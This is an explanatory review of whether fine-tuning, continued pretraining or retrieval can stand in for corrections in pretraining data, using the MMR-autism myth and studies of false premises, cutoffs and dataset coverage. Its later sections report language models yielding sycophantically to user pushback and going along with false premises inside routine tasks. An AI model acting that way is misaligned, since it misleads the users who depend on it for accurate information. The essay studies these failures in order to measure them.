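# Whether retrieval or fine-tuning on corrections can replace pretraining coverage in teaching language models to reject known falsehoods

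## How language models learn claims and how they can be corrected

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is a known falsehood, meaning a false claim for which a public correction exists. It originated in a paper on 12 children that Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published in the British medical journal The Lancet in 1998. The paper turned tens of thousands of parents against the vaccine, according to *Lancet retracts 12-year-old article linking autism to MMR vaccines* (Eggertson, 2010). Later research firmly contradicts the claim. *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (UN News, 2025) describes a World Health Organization committee that reviewed 31 studies and again found no causal link. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) covers a newer study of children vaccinated before age two, which also found no link.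 People in power still repeat the claim. In August 2026, *Trump's False MMR Vaccine Claims* (McDonald, 2026) corrected the US president's suggestion that splitting the combined shot would reduce the number of children with autism.

All of these corrections are corrective text, meaning text in which someone declares a claim false, withdrawn or superseded, or states what is true instead. But they don't all correct the same thing. When The Lancet (2010) retracted the paper, its editors cited false statements about how the children came to the study and about ethics approval. Their notice does not address whether the vaccine causes autism, so someone who read only the notice would have good reason to distrust the paper but would need other sources for evidence on the vaccine.

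A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Corrective text can reach the model at three points. It may be in the huge text collection used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers may add it in later training, which uses a smaller set of texts that they choose. It may also be in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with a request.

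Which of these is possible depends partly on when the correction was published. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for one of the company's models, gives January 2026 as the end of the training data and June 9, 2026 as the release date. The Lancet's retraction had almost sixteen years to spread across the web before that cutoff. McDonald's fact-check came out two months after the release, so that model could receive it only through further training or a prompt.

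### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token or split into "learn" and "-ing". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Whatever the model has retained about vaccines is in these weights, not in a separate table of facts that an engineer could edit.

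Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the next-token loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over every token in the document. Each token adds a penalty that depends on how likely the model made it, given everything before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). If it gave that token a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, then shifts them slightly so that the text it has just processed becomes more probable.

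The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its data and training code, pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the model gained "most of its knowledge" at this stage. The team then trained it with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens from a more carefully selected collection, and later on roughly 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. Most of the text that could correct a model therefore appears in pretraining, where nobody selects it claim by claim.

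### Why a model may repeat a popular falsehood

The loss measures how well the model's probabilities match the text, regardless of whether the text is true. Suppose that an opening phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training data, and that 300 of those passages go on to assert the vaccine myth while 700 deny it. If the model gives the myth probability q, its average penalty at that point is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. A model that has learned this data perfectly will therefore assert the myth three times in ten after that phrase. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, gives the general result that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises the loss recovers the true next-token probabilities of its training text.

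The probabilities also depend on the preceding text. The 30 per cent above is an average over many kinds of document. The myth's share might be close to zero after an opening in the style of a medical textbook, and close to 100 per cent after one in the style of an anti-vaccine forum. So the same weights can produce the correction in one conversation and the falsehood in another, without any failure of learning.

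Developers leave some errors in the training data, sometimes deliberately. The K2 Team did not check most of its model-written training documents for correctness, arguing that a wrong answer such as 2+2=5 is one bad token among thousands of good ones, and that discarding the whole document would waste the rest. That seems right for scattered errors, which differ from one another and mostly cancel out, but not for a popular falsehood, which thousands of documents repeat.

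Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have written. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50 per cent. Against random errors, the largest model in this comparison (86 million weights) scored 59.0 per cent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. Against the consistent false rules, no size of model preferred the correct solution, and the largest scored 48.8 per cent. Correct solutions were slightly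 preferred over one false rule of a different construction, so consistency doesn't always protect an error. These are tiny models doing school algebra, and the percentages won't carry over to claims about vaccines. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that next-token training filters out consistent falsehoods by itself.

The problem can be worse for claims that were once respectable, because they had years to accumulate in print before anyone corrected them. One reason for concern about chatbots, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), is that outdated medical information is more common than new information, and models can favour whatever is most common.

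*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard test of whether language models imitate human error. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely under the training data. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

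The most capable models now tend to score highest on TruthfulQA, but high scores have become hard to interpret because they may reflect memorised answers or test-taking cues as much as resistance to misconceptions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then found that six surface features of the answers, chiefly the number of negations, were enough to classify them correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. *BenchMarker* (2026) detected 47 per cent of the TruthfulQA items online, where they can end up in training data.

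### The training cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its pretraining data contains little or nothing. Developers usually announce a single date, but the actual boundary is less sharp. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, in line with the company's stated cutoff. Those for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, averaging 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The middle score is lower partly because of caution, since the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions from that period. But people have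 also had less time to write about recent events, and the same is true of recent corrections.

A model's knowledge cutoff can also differ by source. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that the effective cutoff for a given resource is often far from the date the developer reports. Web crawls contain old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses some of them. The training data may therefore include the uncorrected version of a page that its publisher has since fixed.

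A model can give outdated advice with no sign of doubt when a correction appears after its training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds. The European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024, some months after the model's likely cutoff.

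### Correcting a model after pretraining

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its most familiar form, the dataset consists of questions and good answers, so a correction might pair the question "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" with the answer "No" and a short explanation. The loss is nearly the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the answer tokens count towards it, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) sets out in its training recipe. The model still processes the question but is not trained to predict its words. Training therefore adjusts the weights to produce a particular reply after a particular kind of question. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect extends to an essay, a summary or a piece of health advice that touches on the same claim.

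Developers can also use continued pretraining, which keeps the original training objective and applies it to plain documents such as retraction notices, fact-checks and review articles. The model is trained to predict every token, including the names, dates and reasons that surround the correction, so the training signal is the same kind that these documents would have provided during the original pretraining. However, the documents now come last and in a much smaller batch, after the weights have already absorbed the falsehood. Further training also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages knowledge or abilities that the model already had.

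In retrieval, a search system looks for documents relevant to the user's question and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to predict its answer. In the notation above, a closed-book answer (one without retrieved documents) comes from p(answer | question; θ). Fine-tuning and continued pretraining replace the weights θ, while retrieval keeps them and adds the retrieved documents to the condition, giving p(answer | document, question; θ).

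Information in the weights is available for every request, even when nobody raises the subject, but changing it takes training and may have side effects. Information in the prompt is easy to inspect, and its owner can update it within minutes, but it only helps with requests that include it. Pęzik and colleagues point out that even a model with access to search may fail to recognise that a question depends on recent information, or may get incomplete results. When the information is in the prompt, what the model learned in training still influences its answer.

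### When a later correction is a substitute

Pretraining coverage is how much corrective text about a claim the pretraining data contains, and in what forms. Two models could be identical except that only the first had such text in its pretraining data. The second could then be corrected by fine-tuning, continued pretraining or retrieval. This later correction is a substitute for pretraining coverage if the second model then rejects the claim just as the first does, across the same kinds of use and for as long.

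"The same rejection" means rejecting the falsehood as reliably as the first model does, and that model may be far from perfect. If a model with good coverage still repeats the myth once in twenty answers, a later correction that achieves the same rate has succeeded. The standard also depends on how much coverage the first model had. A model trained on a single retraction notice sets a much lower standard than one trained on fifteen years of articles about the MMR affair.

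To cover "the same kinds of use", a correction must also work when nobody asks about the claim directly. For example, a parent who asks a chatbot to draw up a vaccination schedule "that avoids the autism risk" assumes the falsehood rather than asking about it. For retrieval, the comparison has to cover the whole system, including search. A company that runs its own chatbot can make sure that a search happens, but a developer who publishes weights for others to download cannot. A correction that exists only in a document index does not help people who run those weights without the index.

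How long a correction lasts depends on where it is held. A correction in the model's weights has to survive later training, and developers usually train a model in more than one round. Later training doesn't erase a correction in the prompt, but the correction has to be supplied again with every request.

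## What counts as rejecting a false claim

A correction can change a model's answer to one question about a claim without changing its other answers about that claim. This section distinguishes five kinds of rejection and uses the MMR claim to illustrate each.

| Form of rejection | Example request | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the truth | "What have large studies found about autism in children who had the MMR vaccine?" | Report that the studies found no link |
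| Judging the claim | "True or false: the MMR vaccine causes autism." | Answer "false" |
| Challenging a false premise | "How soon after the MMR vaccine do the signs of autism appear?" | Point out that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, instead of giving a number of weeks |
| Holding the rejection under argument | "You're wrong. My nephew changed the week after his jab." | Stand by its earlier answer and explain why the story isn't good evidence |
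| Acting on the rejection | "Plan my baby's vaccinations. Her brother is autistic." | Schedule the MMR vaccine for the usual age |

A model could pass the true-or-false test and still answer the question about signs with "usually within two weeks". Another might correct the premise of that question but concede, after the story about the nephew, that some children are probably vulnerable. A third might keep rejecting the claim in conversation but, as an assistant with access to the family's calendar, postpone the vaccine for two years to be safe.

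The last two forms overlap with what some researchers call belief depth, meaning how far a model uses a trained-in claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally like ordinary knowledge. Each of the five forms doesn't always require the one before it. For example, a model can recognise a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one.

### Generation and verification

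Generation means producing the right answer to a question, and verification means judging whether a proposed answer is right. Verification looks easier because the model only has to choose between two words, whereas in generation it has to pick the right name or number from its whole vocabulary. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured the two abilities separately while teaching models new facts.

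The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The facts covered politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. The researchers wrote each fact as ten differently worded statements and fine-tuned models on these, never on questions. They used two sizes from each of four model families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. After every pass through the data, they tested the models with open questions, such as what cures the disease, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given drug cures it.

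A verification score has to combine two abilities, namely accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues define verification utility as

U = (1 − α) × P(accept | correct answer) + α × P(reject | incorrect answer)

where α is the probability that a user proposes an incorrect answer. They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is what a model would score by always giving the more common verdict.

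For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted the correct final score 80 per cent of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time. If half of all proposals are incorrect, its utility is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84, which is 0.34 better than always saying "correct". If only one proposal in ten is incorrect, its utility is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808, which is lower than the 0.9 for always saying "correct". The rejection rate is the relevant measure for known falsehoods, because average utility can be high even when the rejection rate is low.

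During acquisition, one of the experiment's three phases, the models learned the invented facts. All of them could verify a fact before they could generate it. In most, the gap closed with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model never fully caught up. The training loss didn't reveal the gap, because it could fall steadily while a model could still generate almost none of the facts. A falling loss on a set of corrections therefore doesn't show that the model will state the corrected fact when asked.

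The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated real-world facts derived from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer. A true-or-false test can therefore make a fact look retained when the model can no longer state it.

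### When the old and new answers are both accepted

The updating phase comes closest to a correction. Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer, then trained the models on the new sentences alone. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old answer and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

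Someone who tested such a model only with open questions would think the update had worked completely. But a user who had heard the old answer and asked whether it was correct would get a yes.

This experiment doesn't show that models are unable to learn that something is false, because they were never told that the old answer was wrong. They saw many sentences saying that one drug was a cure, and then many saying that another was. Accepting both isn't a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures. Testing explicit refutation would have required adding sentences such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Blue Striped Axzazari".

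The result is relevant to corrections that state what is true without rejecting the old claim. For example, a web page that gives the European Union's new limit for lead in workers' blood, without mentioning that the old one no longer applies, is like the sentences in this experiment. Fact-checks and retraction notices differ because they name the claim they refute or the paper they withdraw. Davidson and colleagues suspect that new information in the real world seldom comes with an explicit cancellation of the old. However, explicit refutations are plentiful for widely publicised falsehoods such as the MMR claim.

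The experiment differs from correcting a real falsehood in other ways. The models had learned the obsolete answer only in the acquisition phase, whereas the vaccine myth has circulated since 1998. The training sentences were short, explicit, and far more uniform than ordinary web text. The researchers also taught the facts by fine-tuning models already trained to chat, so the effect of the same updates during pretraining remains untested.

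Models can also repeat outdated content after real updates, as *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found with revised medical guidance. They retained outdated content in 10.7 per cent of cases where a revision had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0 per cent where it had added something new. Some answers mixed old and new guidance, and these would pass a test that checks only for the new recommendation.

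### Natural experiments on frontier models

The companies behind the most capable models don't let outsiders control the training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore tested GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on three kinds of facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index (high coverage), scores of National Basketball Association games (medium) and winning lottery numbers (low), all from 2002 to 2024.

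The models could neither generate nor verify the least covered facts. With more coverage they could verify but not generate them, and with the most they could do both. They reached this last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers. The three datasets differ in more than coverage, since a lottery draw has several arbitrary numbers and a closing price is just one. The improvement over the years within each dataset is better evidence of coverage's effect, because the type of fact stays the same.

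Some models were also better at accepting correct statements than at rejecting incorrect ones. Averaged over the three datasets, GPT 5.4 accepted 82 per cent of correct statements but rejected only 64 per cent of incorrect ones. With a higher reasoning setting, which lets the model write more intermediate steps before answering, it accepted 90 per cent and rejected 61 per cent. The same change lowered the rejection rate of GPT 5.4 mini, a smaller version, from 54 to 43 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such bias at the low setting, where it accepted 82 per cent of correct statements and rejected 83 per cent of incorrect ones, and hardly any at the higher setting. More reasoning therefore does not reliably stop models from accepting false statements, and sometimes makes them accept more.

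A fourth dataset tested for the multi-verse state using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. Some false statements gave a song a rank that it had held a few weeks before or after the stated week. The models rejected these less often than statements that named a random song from the top ten. After adjustment for the year and the number of weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40 per cent lower for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was largest for adjacent weeks.

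I would not lean on this as evidence about corrections.

A chart position from another week is a true fact about a different date, not a false claim. Gemini 3 Flash also went wrong about as often with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion among similar facts than an old answer persisting after it was replaced. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with earlier weeks, which fits the multi-verse account better.

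### When a request takes the claim for granted

A false premise is a false claim that a question or request takes for granted. The user isn't asking whether the claim is true, so the model has to bring up the error itself.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests models on the same claims in five increasingly insistent wordings. One claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies west). The wordings range from a request to verify the claim to a demand for a comprehensive report confirming it. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with 84.0 per cent of false claims in the mildest wording, 76.4 per cent in the middle one and 58.8 per cent in the strongest. With reasoning off, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7 per cent in the mildest wording to 15.5 per cent in the strongest.

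The claims stay the same across wordings, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on true claims rose from 80.3 to 91.4 per cent as the wording became more insistent, because it was agreeing more often whether the claim was true or false. Sathyanathan and colleagues also cite earlier tests of implicit misinformation by Guo and colleagues, in which models likewise reinforced false assumptions. Some of the failures under more insistent wordings are debatable, though, because a user who demands a report supporting a claim might want a one-sided text.

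Everyday tasks can have a similar effect. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, each presented both on its own and inside a routine task. One premise appeared in a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". Given only this request, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date, stating that the car reached customers in 2012. The researchers then added that the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose in a particular file format, with nothing beyond what the request outlined. The model then described the car's public debut in 2008 as a fact.

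A false premise counts as a case of correction suppression if the model corrects it when it appears alone but accepts it without hedging in at least one of up to ten task versions.

| Model | Premises corrected on their own | Share of these suppressed in a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
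| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These percentages overstate how often a user would get an uncorrected answer, because a model counts as failing if it fails even one version in ten. In a separate comparison by Chen and colleagues, when a prompt combined all the added elements, GPT-5.1 fully accepted the premise 30.0 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 60.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 4.0 per cent. With the bare premise, the rate was 3.3 per cent or less for all three.

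The added elements also include instructions such as "no disclaimers needed", and a model that follows them is partly doing what the user asked. Background about the user made little difference by itself, while limits on length and extra commentary made more. When told to state the premise as fact without caveats, GPT-5.1 complied 90.0 per cent of the time. This is still a failure to reject the claim, but a rather different one from overlooking an error in an ordinary request.

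Not all of the premises are known falsehoods, either. Some concern invented events, such as a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody has had reason to correct in public. Qwen3.5-9B was most susceptible to made-up product versions (68.4 per cent) and least susceptible to achievements credited to the wrong person (28.2 per cent). Models might therefore reject famous, often-corrected claims more reliably than the averages suggest.

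Chen and colleagues argue that the models' internal states still register an error when their answers don't mention it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false words was nearly identical whether or not the model went on to correct them, and the model assigned the words about the same low probability in both cases. This evidence is suggestive, but would be stronger with a comparison to true versions of the same sentences. Their intervention is more persuasive. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a false premise and when it went along with one, then added that difference to its internal states as it wrote. The model then corrected or at least questioned 58.2 per cent of 134 premises it had previously let pass. The added signal was the same for every premise and contained no facts about the premises' subjects, so much of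 the relevant knowledge must already have been in the weights. The method also cut the model's score on a general reasoning test from 77.6 to 61.0 per cent.

A model with excellent pretraining coverage may still fail to reject a false claim that appears inside a task, so such a failure doesn't prove that the correction never reached the model.

A model can also challenge too many premises. One that disputes them all would get a perfect score on a test with only false premises. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) warns that weak checking of premises makes answers to ordinary questions worse, so the benchmarks it uses mix false premises with true ones. Cancer-Myth, for example, has 100 test questions of each kind. A fair MMR test would also include a question about a real side effect, such as fever, which the model should answer without objecting.

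### Holding the rejection under argument

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to align its answers with the user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) restrict the term to inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. Across 14 models, they found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The test messages include moral questions and users' opinions of themselves as well as factual claims, so the figure isn't specific to falsehoods. Still, it suggests that a model could correct the MMR myth for an anonymous tester but challenge it less firmly with a user whose profile mentions distrust of vaccines.

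The user's reply also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of proposing an answer. He asked fairly small models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, short trivia questions and varied the follow-up. Naming a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into incorrect ones, with or without the words "you are wrong". Saying only "I think that's wrong" also led the models away from correct answers, but it hardly ever fixed incorrect ones. Naming the right answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, depending on the phrasing.

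A model that accepts a user's correction hasn't necessarily become better at rejecting the falsehood, since it may adopt whichever answer the user mentioned last. To tell the difference, a tester would have to argue for the myth after the model has accepted the correction. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which models that initially answered correctly came to accept misinformation after longer persuasion.

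The style of argument may matter less than expected. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency-care conversations and found that models gave way 35.1 to 39.3 per cent of the time, depending on which of five persuasion tactics was used. The differences between tactics were not statistically significant.

Anthropic tests responses to false premises and honesty under pressure separately. Its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0 per cent on false premises and 95.4 per cent on honesty under pressure, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walk-through of the company's published evaluations. The tests use different questions, so the scores don't show which is harder in general, but either score alone would give an incomplete picture of the model.

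### Acting on the rejection

When a parent asks for a vaccination plan, the prompt may contain no false statement for the model to correct. The plan can still reflect a myth about vaccines, for example by delaying a dose or including an unnecessary warning.

*BlindToChange* (2026) describes an earlier test by Li and Goyal that distinguishes direct questions about an updated fact from indirect ones, whose answers change if the update is true. Models memorised the updates but still failed the indirect questions. In the vaccine case, "Does MMR cause autism?" is direct, and "Should we delay the vaccine for our younger child?" is indirect.

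A model may fail to act even on information it has available while it works. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies models that move around simple grid worlds described in text, and compares their moves with what they report about their surroundings and what researchers can read from their internal states. The reports and internal states often reflected the relevant information more reliably than the moves did. Grid worlds are very different from medical advice, and the measurements don't identify the cause of each failure, but the results are a reason not to infer a model's actions from its answers.

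A tester can look for such an influence by requesting the same vaccination plan twice, mentioning the autistic brother in only one request. If the MMR date changes only when the brother is mentioned, the myth is still affecting the model's output, even if the model rejects it when asked directly.

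## How much corrective text is in pretraining data

Some falsehoods have tens of thousands of corrections in a pretraining dataset, and others have none. Pretraining coverage has four dimensions:

- whether the data contains any corrective text about the claim
- how many documents contain it
- whether the correction is linked to the claim, for example by quoting it
- how the volume of corrective text compares with the volume of text that repeats the claim

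Even when pretraining data contains a correction, the correction may be only weakly linked to the false claim. A fact-check of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism normally states the claim and rejects it on the same page, so the claim and correction are closely linked. A retraction notice that gives only the paper's title and page numbers has a much weaker link to a blog post that describes the findings without naming the paper.

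*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in their pretraining data, and that this holds across languages. But a correction competes with a false claim in the same data, so the frequency of the false claim matters too.

### Supporting and opposing documents

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated both halves for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They searched public pretraining datasets for documents that mention both parts of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim they took up to 100 documents in which the two terms appear close together, and had GPT-4o label each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support ratio leaves out the unclear documents:

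R = supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing)

These are some of the results for Dolma, a dataset of 2.3 trillion tokens:

| Claim | Support ratio | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

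The last two claims have the same number of supporting documents but very different ratios. OLMo Instruct, a model trained on Dolma, denied the microchip claim when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but did not deny the magnet claim. Across the 12 claims, the support ratio tracked the errors of OLMo and another model, Alpaca, more closely than the number of supporting documents did. One would expect this if models learn proportions, which the loss function rewards. Still, 12 claims is a small sample, and magnets for arthritis may sound more plausible than microchips in vaccines.

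By the same estimate, roughly 100,000 Dolma documents reject the claimed link between vaccines and autism, more than twice as many as support it. Few other falsehoods are likely to have that much corrective text.

### Which claims fact-checkers cover

Nobody has counted the corrective text for all known falsehoods, but databases of fact-checks show which languages and topics professional corrections cover most. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations checked between January 2019 and April 2024. English accounted for 31.6 per cent of the claims, Arabic for 13.7 per cent, Spanish for 10.6 per cent, and 48 other languages for the rest. Nearly 30 per cent concerned politics and government, 17.3 per cent health and medicine, and 12.6 per cent international relations and conflicts.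 Science and technology was among the smaller categories.

Most of these claims probably have only one fact-check each. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, grouped about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages by the similarity of the claims. At their preferred similarity threshold, 88.2 per cent of the fact-checks matched no other. Looser and stricter thresholds gave figures from 67.6 to 92.9 per cent. Only about a third of the claims with several fact-checks had them in more than one language, usually within the same language family. Pretraining data may therefore contain a false claim in one language and its only fact-check in another.

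These databases understate the amount of corrective text because they leave out news reports, encyclopedias, medical websites and other places where people correct errors. They also record what fact-checkers published rather than what ended up in a model's pretraining data.

The supply of corrective text may shrink. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 30 per cent of fact-checking organisations expected to publish less as a result and 8 per cent thought they might close. If a language has only one such organisation, its closure would end professional fact-checking in that language.

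### Why a published correction may be missing

A correction published years before a model's training cutoff can still be missing from its pretraining data, for example because the publisher blocks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Publishers list which crawlers they block in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this file, but those run by the major AI companies generally respect it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on thousands of news sites. In May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. About 48 per cent of the reputable sites and 3 per cent of the misinformation sites barred the crawler of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many pretraining datasets.

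The gap is recent, since only 23 per cent of the reputable sites barred any AI crawler in September 2023. Archives from before then still contain many of the sites' pages, so the blocking should affect new corrections more than old ones. The size of the effect is unknown because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied the sites' instructions to crawlers, not the contents of any training dataset.

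Developers also discard most of what the crawlers collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma, to web pages with reader comments, and only 7.2 per cent passed. The filters select for traits such as English text, suitable length and good writing, and do not favour pages that correct errors.

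Web crawls can also contain more old copies of a page than corrected ones. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama, another public dataset, were versions from before 2023, even though the dataset includes a full 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

Finally, the correction may be in a separate document that is missing from the pretraining data. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a notice stating what the text should say, but the original stays online unchanged.

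### Official corrections in four public datasets

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for the effects of this practice in law, Internet standards and science. For law, Gracia gathered corrigenda that fix only the French, Italian or English version of an EU law, then searched for each affected passage in EurlexResources, a dataset of EU legislation. The search could distinguish the wrong wording from the right one for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset contained the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5 per cent).

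The figure is so high because the dataset holds laws as first published. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked. A dataset built from the EU's consolidated texts, which incorporate corrections, should give a very different result. Many of the errors are also trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a number, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule, and only 20 did if changes of scope are excluded. In one serious error, the French version of a directive on the working time of road transport workers requires employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

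The same kind of error also appears on ordinary websites. In FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, Gracia found the uncorrected text of at least 124 of 1,764 corrected EU errors, nearly all on sites outside the EU institutions. A further check lowered the count to about 116. In a sample of FineWeb, its English-language counterpart, he searched for 2,321 verified errata to the documents that define how the Internet works. At least 60 of the errors were still in pages crawled more than a month after someone had reported them, and the corrected text of only two of those 60 also appeared in a page crawled after the report. Counting from the date the erratum's record was last updated, instead of the date it was reported, reduces the 60 errors to two, mainly because a migration in 2019 changed many of the update dates.

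The low percentages (7.0 and 2.6) are minimums. Many of the other passages may have been missing from the collections, so we can't assume they were present in corrected form.

Gracia matched the titles of 38,422 retracted papers against peS2o, a collection of research papers in Dolma, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79 per cent of a sample of 145 of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

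However, a retracted paper is not necessarily false. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 per cent of the matches, plagiarism for 11 per cent and duplicate publication for 10 per cent. A plagiarised paper may be accurate. A model can also learn that a retracted finding is wrong from later studies that contradict it, even if they never mention the retraction.

Several of Gracia's quality checks failed, and he reports them all. His search of the legal dataset was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. He changed the search rule after seeing the mistakes, and the new rule was right in all 30 cases of a fresh sample. His matching of retracted papers was right in 25 of 30 cases. He then measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were right, and adjusted the total. He tried twice to estimate how often web pages copy EU errors, but both attempts failed, so he reports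 a minimum count instead.

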